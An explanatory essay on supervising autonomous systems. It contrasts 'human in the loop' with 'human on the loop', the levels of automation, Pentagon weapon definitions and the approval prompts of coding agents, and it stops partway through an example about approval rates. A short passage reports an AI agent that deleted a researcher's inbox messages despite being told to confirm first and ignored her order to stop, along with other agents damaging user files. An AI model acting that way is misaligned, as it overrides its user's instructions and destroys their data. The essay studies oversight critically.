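# Humans in the Loop and on the Loop: Supervising Autonomous Systems and the Transparency It Requires

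## Supervisory control, situation awareness and levels of automation

An autonomous system carries out a task without a person steering every step, so the people who build and use it have to decide what role a person keeps. In one common arrangement, a human in the loop, the system cannot complete an action until a person performs or approves a step, as when a software agent drafts a payment and waits for a click. In another, a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a supervisor stops or changes the action, as when a ship's autopilot alters course while an officer watches and can override it. The same choice arises with drones, cars and weapons. Most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from human factors, the field between engineering and psychology that studies how people work with machines.

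### What a supervisor does

In supervisory control, a person plans, instructs, monitors and intervenes while a computer does the continuous work of controlling a process. Because the person deals with the computer only now and then, one person can supervise several processes at once. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, compare this to air traffic control, where one controller can handle many aircraft because the pilots on board do the flying.

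Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), divided the supervisor's work into five functions, which usually follow one another in a cycle: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The supervisor might be, for example, a coastguard operator who has a drone search a strip of sea for a missing boat.

She plans before the launch. She uses the currents and the boat's last position to decide which strip to search, chooses a search pattern and a flying height, and works out how much fuel the drone needs to get home.

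She then teaches the computer her plan by entering waypoints, height limits, camera settings and an instruction for what the drone should do if the radio link drops. Teaching can be fiddly. In an early MIT system for undersea robot arms, the operator taught an arm to unscrew a nut by recording a grasp and a half-turn, then adding a test. After each half-turn the arm pulled on the nut, and if the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm repeated the sequence.

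Once the drone is flying, she monitors it by comparing its position with the route and watching the fuel, engine and video. Forty minutes in, she sees something orange outside the search strip, so she intervenes by suspending the pattern and sending the drone to look. She would also intervene if the plan ran out or the computer needed help. After the landing, she learns that the drone used more fuel in the headwind than she had allowed for and that glare hid the water at that camera angle, so she will change tomorrow's plan.

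Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, add that harder tasks call for more planning and teaching, and that the need to monitor and intervene depends on how well the operator did both. If our operator forgets to enter a height limit before takeoff, she faces an emergency in flight. Much of the human control therefore happens before the system moves. Although our operator approves nothing in flight, she has already chosen nearly everything the drone does.

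### Loops inside loops

In engineering, a loop is a feedback circuit that measures a system's state, compares it with the desired state and corrects the difference. An unmanned aircraft has several such loops, one inside another. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) describe three of them in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*.

The innermost loop, motion control, keeps the aircraft in stable flight. It must obey aerodynamics from moment to moment, and a person who works in it relies on trained reflex. The next loop, navigation, gets the aircraft to its waypoints on time and keeps it out of no-fly zones. In the outermost loop, mission and payload management, somebody examines the sensor data and decides how to act on it. That takes judgement and abstract reasoning, which Cummings and her co-authors thought in 2007 that automation could not in general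 supply. A check on the aircraft's health (engine, fuel, communications) runs across all three loops, and a busy operator attends to it only intermittently.

If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail with it. A drone that has stalled will not reach its waypoint. So when the inner loop needs a person's attention, it has to come first, and the other loops get whatever attention is left. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1999 Predator drone accident in Bosnia, in which ice formed on the aircraft and the extra work of dealing with it delayed the operators' response past the critical point. They argue that automatic flight control would have prevented the accident. This is plausible, but they assert it in one sentence and do not test it.

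A person can be inside one of these loops and outside another. The coastguard operator manages the mission but has no part in motion control, while a driver who obeys a satnav steers the car but does not choose the route. In an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, operators who redirected cruise missiles in flight worked only in the mission loop, because the missiles flew and navigated by themselves. We therefore cannot answer "Is there a human in the loop?" until somebody specifies which loop. For example, we cannot infer who or what picks an armed drone's targets from the fact that a pilot lands it by hand.

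### Situation awareness and workload

To do any of this well, a supervisor needs the right knowledge at the right moment. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, and Mica Endsley's usual definition divides it into three levels. At level 1, the operator perceives what is happening, such as that a drone has 40 per cent of its fuel left. At level 2, she understands what this means, in this case that the drone has too little fuel for this point on its route. At level 3, she projects what will happen next, which is that the drone will come down in the sea unless it turns back within ten minutes.

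Improving one level of situation awareness does not necessarily improve the others. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, asked five experienced military drone operators to monitor the health of five simulated aircraft. At first the operators saw one aircraft at a time and had to compare thirteen readings with a paper checklist, on which the correct values changed with the stage of flight. Checking a single aircraft took five minutes, and tracing a fault to its source took thirteen minutes on average. The researchers then put all five aircraft on one screen and marked each reading as intact, warning or fault. Operators now noticed a fault in about five seconds, and a check took two minutes. They got no better at finding the source of a fault or at noticing that an aircraft had drifted off its route. In Endsley's terms, the new display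 helped them perceive faults but did little to help them understand them. The study was small, and because the same operators used both displays, at least a month apart, practice may explain part of the gain.

A study by Roth and colleagues, summarised by Mitchell and colleagues, found problems at the higher levels of situation awareness. People could follow the mission plans that automated controllers made for a group of unmanned aircraft, but they could not work out the reasons behind them, so they could not judge whether a plan was good or predict what would happen if they changed it. A supervisor is out of the loop when she no longer knows what the system is doing well enough to take over or correct it.

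Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to the person's mental capacity. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it in several ways.

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask people about it. In the best-known questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, they rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Test pilots have the older Cooper-Harper scale of 1969, which uses a decision tree to rate how the aircraft handles. According to *Decision Tree Rating Scales for Workload Estimation*, the scale was sensitive to changes in turbulence and stability during an instrument landing task, and it suits manual control. There is much less for such a scale to measure when a supervisor may not touch the controls for an hour.

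Another way to measure workload is to add a second task, such as answering messages, and time the replies. Slower replies suggest that the main task leaves less spare capacity. Mitchell and colleagues used both ratings and response times. They also cite earlier research that capped the share of time an operator can spend interacting with the system at about 70 per cent. Some researchers use bodily signals instead. Wilson and Russell slowed a simulated combat drone when such signals showed that its operator was under strain, and the operators hit more targets.

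None of these measures can replace the others. A person may feel comfortable but still respond slowly, or may answer a message quickly without having understood the fuel gauge.

### Ten levels of automation

According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), researchers used to assign each task entirely to the person or to the machine. They later became interested in intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep the operator involved and so preserve situation awareness. Nearly everyone cites the scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of remotely controlled vehicles for underwater work. Fully autonomous undersea robots did not exist then, and human divers were near their depth limits, so the interesting designs lay between full autonomy and human diving.

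The middle column below paraphrases their ten levels. The right-hand column spells out what each implies if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
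| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | **The computer acts** |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no reference to the person | The computer acts |

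The computer may make the same suggestion on the same screen at levels 5 and 6, but at level 5 it acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes. The older aviation terms are management by consent for level 5 and management by exception for level 6. From level 7 upwards the scale provides for no veto, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards.

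Mitchell and colleagues argue that any given task has a best level of automation. They reason that more automation generally lowers workload in routine operations and that people perform best at moderate workload, so performance must peak at an intermediate level. The first premise is limited to routine operations, as they acknowledge, but a supervisor matters most when operations stop being routine. For the second, they rely on the Yerkes-Dodson law, an inverted-U curve. That law began in 1908 with mice learning under electric shocks, so applying it to the workload of drone operators is an analogy that needs its own evidence.

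Their list of drawbacks is more useful than the curve. Too much automation can erode skill and situation awareness and make it harder to diagnose failures and take over. Too little can overload memory under time pressure and leave results exposed to human bias and inconsistency. They also list complacency and boredom under too little automation, whereas Chen and colleagues expect complacency at the opposite end, at level 10, where the person only watches. Both could be right, since tedious manual work and empty watching are both dull, but the disagreement shows how little we can predict about the person from the level number alone.

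### Four stages, each with its own level

The main criticism of the scale is that a single number doesn't show which function the designers have automated. Sheridan himself helped to correct this. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

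If the coastguard drone's software can propose a descent for a closer look but must wait for the operator's approval, the drone is at level 5 on the single scale. It is at level 5 whether it streams all of its video to her or discards every frame that the software classes as empty water. Her power to approve is the same in both cases, but in the second she will never see a boat that the software mistook for a wave, however carefully she reviews the software's proposals. The single scale doesn't capture this difference because it mostly describes the deciding stage. Chen and colleagues print it as a list of levels of "decision and action selection".

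When functions run at different levels of automation, it is harder to keep track of what the operator is doing and what the system is doing. That confusion can cancel out the benefit of setting each function's level separately. Porat and colleagues cite a simulation by Calhoun and colleagues in which operators assigned sensor tasks to drones and then settled the drones' flight plans. The operators did better when both tasks ran at the same level of automation.

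A more basic objection is that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the human-factors researcher David Kaber on this point in their reply to him. The models' predictions do not match observations in real control rooms well, and teamwork and trust seem to matter too. The levels and stages are therefore best used to describe a design, since they let one state exactly what a person may approve or veto, in which loop and at which stage. Experiments are needed to determine whether the person will do it well.

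### Where the two phrases came from

The phrase "in the loop" comes from control engineering, where engineers who modelled a human operator as one component of a feedback circuit wrote of systems with a "man in the loop". In the simplest case, the person watches the gap between the commanded state and the actual one and moves the controls to close it, so removing the person breaks the circuit.

"On the loop" appears in US Air Force planning by 2009, and may be older. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009), the service's two top leaders approved its plan for unmanned aircraft on 23 June of that year. The plan extended to 2047, but the U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) superseded it. The planners used "man on the loop" to explain supervisory control. They kept "man in the loop" for a near-term scheme in which automation would fly basic mission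 profiles so that crews could handle more than one aircraft. Later, they expected people to be less and less "in the loop" and increasingly "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. They left it to political and military leaders to decide whether machines should make lethal decisions at all, once those leaders had resolved the legal and ethical questions.

The loop they had in mind was the military decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which differs somewhat from the engineer's circuit. They forecast that by 2047 technology would cut this cycle to microseconds or nanoseconds, but they also wanted people to be able to override the system at any moment. These expectations are hard to reconcile, because nobody can veto a decision that takes a microsecond, though a person may still be in time to stop later ones.

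## What separates a human in the loop from a human on the loop

A system with a human in the loop acts only if that person approves, whereas a system with a human on the loop acts unless that person stops it. Suppose a software agent prepares a payment while the clerk who oversees it is at lunch. If the agent needs her approval, the supplier isn't paid until she returns. If she can only cancel the payment, the money may be sent before she gets back.

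The test does not depend on why the person did nothing. The clerk may have checked the payment and been content with it, looked at it without understanding it, or lost her network connection. In each case the system receives no signal, so its designers must decide in advance how it should treat the lack of one. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a remotely piloted aircraft that loses its radio link flies a set pattern, such as a triangle, until its fuel runs low, and then goes home. Meanwhile, nobody on the ground can approve or forbid anything. An aircraft that needed approval for each strike would strike nothing during that time, while one that needed only the absence of a veto could continue striking.

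### Consent and exception

Management by consent and management by exception, levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Both terms come from Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA and listed seven modes of control. Olson and Wuennenberg apply his list to drones in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*. The list runs from direct manual control to autonomous operation, in which no human attention is necessary and intervention may be impossible. The three modes below autonomous operation are, in descending order, management by exception, management by consent and management by delegation. Under delegation, the automation follows the person's specific instructions. Under consent, she gives only general goals, and the automation works out what to do but waits for her permission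 to do it.

Olson and Wuennenberg compare these modes in the case of a drone on a collision course with another aircraft. Under delegation, the operator may hand collision avoidance to the automation, so her display must show whether she has done so and warn her when the automation cannot cope. Under consent, the drone requests approval before it turns. The operator needs enough information and time to judge the proposed turn, and Olson and Wuennenberg cite research suggesting that this is difficult under time pressure. Under exception, the drone turns at once, and she may intervene afterwards if she thinks the turn was a mistake.

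Olson and Wuennenberg suspect that management by exception may demand more of the operator than management by consent, although it looks like less work because nobody has to answer a request. The operator has to recognise what the drone is doing, work out why, and have some means of changing it. They don't measure this, but their argument is good, because a request for consent at least alerts the operator to a decision she would otherwise have to notice for herself.

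They also distinguish autonomy, the ability to act without human input, from authority, the ability to give control inputs that a person cannot override. The do-nothing test deals only with autonomy. A drone under an alert supervisor and a drone that nobody can override will both act if the operator does nothing. To tell them apart, we also have to know whether the operator could have stopped the action.

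### When a veto is usable

To stop an action, a supervisor must notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide to intervene, and act. Each step depends on the one before, so the times add up. The intervention window is the time between the first sign that an action is wrong and the last moment at which it can be stopped. A veto is usable only if

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window*

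The time to notice starts when the sign appears, whether or not the supervisor is looking, so it includes any time she spends on something else. The time to act includes the time her command takes to reach the machine, which can matter when a satellite link connects the two.

Suppose a drone turns towards a restricted area, and its operator has 30 seconds from the first sign on her screen to call it back. If she has nothing else to do, she takes 3 seconds to notice the sign, 6 to understand that this isn't a planned detour, 3 to decide, and 2 to send a command that takes effect, for a total of 14 seconds with 16 to spare. But if she is busy with another vehicle for the first 20 seconds, she takes 23 seconds to notice and 34 to complete the whole response, so the drone crosses the boundary 4 seconds before her command can stop it.

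An average response time can hide this problem. Suppose the operator spends half her shift on such 20-second jobs and never interrupts one, and the drone is equally likely to go astray at any moment. Half the time she is free and responds in 14 seconds. The other half, she has anything from 0 to 20 seconds left on a job, and she responds too late if more than 16 seconds remain. This happens in a fifth of the busy cases, or a tenth of all cases. Her average response takes only 19 seconds, so a designer who compared it with the 30-second window would think the veto was reliable, even though it fails one time in ten. If she takes on more vehicles, she will be busy more often and will fail more often.

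Under consent, the same slow response would instead leave the drone circling at the boundary of the area for 34 seconds, waiting for permission to enter. That delay may be harmless, but 34 seconds might be too long if the drone needed permission to turn away from another aircraft. Consent therefore has a deadline too, and the operator must complete all four steps while the action can still do some good.

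### Hard cases

Many systems perform several kinds of task, and a single label, "in the loop" or "on the loop", does not fit them all. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe a team of unmanned vehicles that search for targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. The vehicles divide the tasks by auction. Each bids for the tasks that would add most to its own plan, and the highest bidder takes the task. Four vehicles can divide ten tasks this way in under a second. They also choose their own paths and refuel without help. But before an armed aircraft releases a weapon, the operator must verify that the target is hostile and approve the release.

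Cummings and her co-authors call this a human-on-the-loop experiment. That is right for searching, which continues if the operator does nothing, but the human is in the loop for weapons release, which needs the operator's approval. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the same split for autonomous aircraft that would accompany crewed fighters. The human flight leads would be "on the loop" for flying but would have to consent to any use of weapons. We should therefore apply the do-nothing test to one action at a time. The actions still affect each other, because the operator approves strikes only on targets that turn up, and which targets turn up depends partly on where the vehicles chose to search.

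The test must also specify which person it applies to. *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, by Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, describes two versions of a disaster game that used the same planning program. Players on foot rescued targets from an imaginary radioactive cloud, and each target needed a pair of players with the right roles, such as a soldier and a transporter to carry fuel. In the first version, the program sent assignments straight to the players while headquarters watched and intervened when it wanted to. In the second, headquarters received each plan first, could edit it, and had to approve it before the players saw anything. Headquarters is on the loop in the first version, because the players get their orders even if it does nothing, and in the loop in the second, because they get no orders until it approves them. The players are in the loop for the rescue itself in both versions,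 because no target moves unless they carry it.

Some systems show an operator an "Approve" button and a countdown, then go ahead anyway if she does nothing. This is management by exception, because her inaction allows the action. If the countdown ended in cancellation instead, the system could act only with her consent. She needs to know which of these applies, and she can't learn it from the button's label.

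The time allowed for a veto can also be too short to use. If a system announces an action and proceeds unless somebody objects within a tenth of a second, it fits the definition of an on-the-loop system. But nobody can react that quickly, so nobody supervises that action, and the system is autonomous. A person may still supervise the longer sequence of actions. For example, an officer who cannot stop an automatic gun's first shot may well be able to stop it from firing the next fifty.

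Suppose a manager approves a software agent's plan to clean up a customer database, then watches the agent delete 400 records. She was in the loop for the plan, since nothing would have happened without her approval. She is at best on the loop for each deletion, and if all 400 take one second in total, she is not even on the loop, because she has no time to intervene.

By approving a list of 400 named records, she approves every deletion in advance, even if she only skimmed the list. But if she approves an instruction to delete "duplicates", the agent picks the records, and she has approved a rule without seeing its results. The designers could give her more control by having the agent stop after every fifty deletions and wait for her to tell it to continue. She would then be in the loop for each batch, though still not for each record.

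Some researchers also use "on the loop" for people who have no veto over individual actions. In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) designed a system in which a language model writes medication instructions for patients. If automatic checks find a problem, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning, the system cannot release the text until a reviewer approves it. The paper calls this reviewer a human in the loop, which agrees with the do-nothing test. Its human on the loop watches overall figures, such as how often the checks raise an alarm, and adjusts the thresholds. She cannot stop an individual text, and by the time she sees a worrying trend, patients may already have many of the texts that passed.

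### The Pentagon's definitions

The US military has had to turn distinctions like these into rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. Its glossary contains neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop". The directive instead classifies weapons by who selects the targets after activation.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the targets | If the operator does nothing after activation | Must the operator be able to stop an attack? |
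|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | The weapon attacks only targets that she has already selected | Not by definition |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | The weapon selects targets and attacks them | Yes, before "unacceptable levels of damage occur" |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | The weapon selects targets and attacks them | Not by definition |

Semi-autonomous weapons correspond roughly to a human in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons to a human on the loop. The match is loose for semi-autonomous weapons because the operator approves a target but not necessarily the shot. The weapon may find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, and time the firing. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back. For missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, the department relies on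 tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets the operator chose.

The department also limits how much one selection can cover. An operator may select a specific group for the weapon to attack, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. A weapon that searches for any tank of that model selects its own targets and is therefore autonomous, however carefully someone chose the model. By the same reasoning, the manager who approved a list of 400 records selected them, while the manager who approved deleting "duplicates" did not select the records to be deleted.

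By definition, an operator-supervised weapon must give its operator time to intervene before damage becomes "unacceptable". That wording allows some damage first, and the department gives no figure. Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must also complete their attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. Within those limits, a supervised weapon attacks unless the operator intervenes. A weapon that cannot stay within them must break off the attack or get further input from the operator before it continues.

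These categories determine how much scrutiny a new weapon receives. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks (more missiles or drones at once than ordinary defences can handle), as long as they target equipment and not people.

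A supervisor has the least time to use a veto during a mass attack, so this exemption makes more sense as a judgement about what should happen when he is too slow. If a ship's defences wait for an officer's approval and he is too slow, the missile hits the ship. If they fire by themselves and he is too slow to stop a mistake, they may destroy something harmless. It seems reasonable to prefer the second risk when only equipment is a permitted target, but that risk is still not small, because an aircraft is equipment and usually has people inside.

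The definitions may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter how he would reduce the risks if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December 2026. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls for clearer definitions and says people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised ones. The mistake is serious because, of the two, only operator-supervised weapons will attack a target that nobody has selected.

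Other official wording is even vaguer. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states at the UN weapons talks for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. None of these phrases specifies what a weapon should do when the operator gives no instruction. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons, but remain divided over whether any rules should be binding.

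### The case against the labels

A defence official says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that Directive 3000.09 has always kept a human "in the loop". The phrase reassures people, but the claim is false by the do-nothing test, because the directive has a category for weapons that select and attack targets without further human input.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to this kind of reassurance. They liken humanwashing to greenwashing and use the word for language that makes a system look as good as possible by mentioning a human without disclosing uncomfortable facts about what the human does. Their argument begins with robotics, where a person can be part of an actual feedback circuit. A system that ranks loan applications has no such circuit. It takes in information from many places and produces a decision, and normally nothing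 returns to the sources.

In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping her informed, usually without expecting her to act. A bank could describe an employee who receives copies of its loan decisions as "in the loop", and customers might think she controls the decisions. Wilson and colleagues think "on the loop" is no clearer. Writers usually use it to mean that a human could intervene but need not, which doesn't specify what she sees or whether her intervention would have any effect.

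The distinction does not depend on the loop metaphor, which Wilson and colleagues are right to call poor. If a bank cannot reject a loan until an employee signs the rejection, she has a power that she would lack if the bank rejected it automatically and let her object afterwards. She has that power whether or not anything flows back to the sources. Wilson and colleagues themselves ask whether a machine acts unless somebody stops it or needs an instruction to act, but they treat this as one question among many, along with what the person can see and when she can step in.

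Their complaint about evidence is harder to answer. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses concentrated in decision tasks. The comparison is demanding because the better of the two may already be very good, but the result undermines the assumption that adding a person improves a decision. They also point out that some protections in European data law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation may escape them by adding a person who does very little.

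On this view, the labels describe the system's design but not what the person is able to do. Even so, the default determines which kind of failure occurs when she is absent, busy or cut off. A system that keeps her in the loop fails to take an action it should have taken, while one that puts her on the loop takes an action it should not have. Designers who cannot guarantee an attentive supervisor can still choose between these failures. Delaying a bank transfer usually does little harm and getting the money back is hard, which favours requiring a person's consent. When two aircraft are about to collide, waiting may be fatal, which favours letting the system act unless someone intervenes.

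However, this reply applies only to people who do nothing. A clerk who is tired of requests may click "Approve" without reading them. A wrong payment then goes out under consent just as it would have under exception, except that she has approved it.

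## Whether approving an action means deciding it

The clerk who clicks "Approve" without reading is still a human in the loop, but whether she decided to pay is a separate question. Anyone who counts on her approval as a safeguard assumes that she did, and that assumption needs four premises:

1. She sees the proposal before the system acts on it.
2. She has the information to judge it.
3. She has the time to judge it.
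4. She is willing to refuse it.

If all four are true, she decides, but only between this action and no action, because the system has already selected which action to propose. If any is false, she can still stop the action, but her approval is poor evidence that the action was sound.

Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Their manual modes are management by consent, in which the agent shows the programmer a command and waits for permission to run it.

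### Proposals that nobody reads

Many programmers avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Others keep the prompts but write rules that exempt some commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had exempted every command beginning with "python". A Python program can do nearly anything its user can do, so that rule approves almost everything in advance. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex users can also approve a type of action for a whole session, which is much like what the manager did in telling an agent to delete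 "duplicates".

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically. We can't estimate from these reports how often unwatched agents go wrong, but they show that a permission system doesn't protect users who have turned it off.

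Sometimes the approval prompt never appears even though the user asked for it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text the agent was supposed to follow. No other software blocked the deletions until she agreed, so by the do-nothing test she was never in the loop.

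People vary in how carefully they read permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, about 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers suspect that more than a third had become less careful.

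### Seeing a proposal without being able to judge it

A person can read a proposal attentively and still lack what she needs to judge it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 pilots of the Boeing 757, an airliner with a flight management computer that can plan and fly most of the route. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions about route, height and speed. The pilots could reject what the automation proposed, and every descent contained a conflict that gave them a reason to do so.

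In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), Olson and Sarter divided such conflicts into two kinds. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is at fault. It may break another rule that applies to the flight, or it may be impossible to follow, as when a controller tells an aircraft to descend to an altitude above its current one. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound, but in carrying it out the automation does less than the pilot expects, more, or something different.

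Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why the extra actions are so hard to catch. Pilots in highly automated cockpits check the readings that should change if the system is doing what they want, rather than scanning every instrument. Suppose a pilot enters a new landing runway and confirms that it appears on the display. Some flight management computers also delete the height restrictions she had entered for the descent, because restrictions for one runway may not suit another. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controllers still expect her to meet those restrictions, but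 she has no reason to look for a deletion she didn't request. An omission is easier to catch because she looks for the expected change and doesn't find it.

Poor displays make this worse. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing the evidence of an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Olson and Sarter also compared text with graphic displays. In the summary of his dissertation on the same questions, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), Olson lists conflict type, time pressure and trust as contributors to poor detection, but not display format.

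He found that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control, which is easy to understand, but also if they had low trust in the automation. The second result is odd, because if missed conflicts came mainly from trusting machines too much, the distrustful pilots should have done better. Perhaps suspicion doesn't help a pilot who doesn't know where to look, or perhaps the pilots who distrusted the automation were the ones who understood it least.

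Bad approvals are usually attributed to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice or action without checking it against other available evidence, but they can also happen because the machine's reasoning is too complex to follow. Olson describes a flight-planning aid that failed to consider where a storm was heading, and pilots often followed its risky suggestions. They showed automation bias if they could easily have checked the storm's track themselves, but Olson blames the aid's complexity. A pilot who cannot follow the reasoning behind a route has trouble telling whether it is good, so training her to trust the aid less would not solve the problem.

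Coding agents put their users in a similar position. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes 31 reports in which the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. One such command was "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so the programmer learns almost nothing from seeing the entire proposal. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had approved an action expecting one result, but the agent did something else.

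### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655* notes that the airliner was on a routine flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai along a designated commercial airway. The captain authorised the missiles. He had the authority to refuse, and correct tracking data were available on his ship from its combat system, Aegis, but he had very little time.

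The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) uses the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the decision to fire. Soon after the airliner took off, a crew member picked up a transponder code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. He had left his equipment set to the range of the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Another crew member, who was reporting the aircraft's range and height, became convinced that a fighter was attacking. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, he reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing.

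The officer who advised Captain Will Rogers on air threats passed this report on as fact. The correct height was on the console in front of him, but he did not check it, and later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was watching a large display that could not show height in real time, and he was busy with a gun battle against Iranian boats and a fault in one of his ship's guns. He had first heard of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided, but General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, judged that he really had less than a minute to decide. When the first missile left the ship, the airliner was ten miles away at about 12,950 feet and still climbing, though several of the crew remembered it at around 7,800 feet.

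Navy medical specialists suggested that the crew member who reported the descent had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what he already believes. The investigators also suggested that he may have mistaken the range on his screen, which was falling, for the height.

Rogers and his adviser accepted a colleague's report without checking it against the combat system, which had the correct information, so this was not automation bias. The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had used the system as his only source.

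Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome, because the aircraft had come from a partly military airfield, was heading for the ship and did not answer warnings. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. No one can know what would have happened without it, but the commander of another ship, the USS Sides, saw a height of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat. The editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* in the Los Angeles Times treats this as proof that a crew could read the data correctly. That is partly fair, but the Sides was not fighting the boats. Its commander also reasoned partly from how close the aircraft would pass to his own ship and from an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, so he may not have recognised an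 airliner either.

Rogers also needed permission to engage from the commander of the joint task force, who gave it when asked. The commander listed three reasons: the Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14, it had reported the aircraft inbound, and he had told the ship to warn the aircraft. The first two reasons came from the crew requesting permission, and the third was his own order. He could have refused, but his approval repeated the crew's judgement and did little to test it.

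### What an approval rate can show

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them wrong. Its reviewer catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly refuses 2 per cent of the good ones. She therefore refuses 5 wrong proposals and approves the other 5. She also refuses about 20 of the 990 good ones, so only one in five of her roughly 25 refusals is justified. The table shows what happens if she catches fewer errors but refuses good proposals at the same rate.

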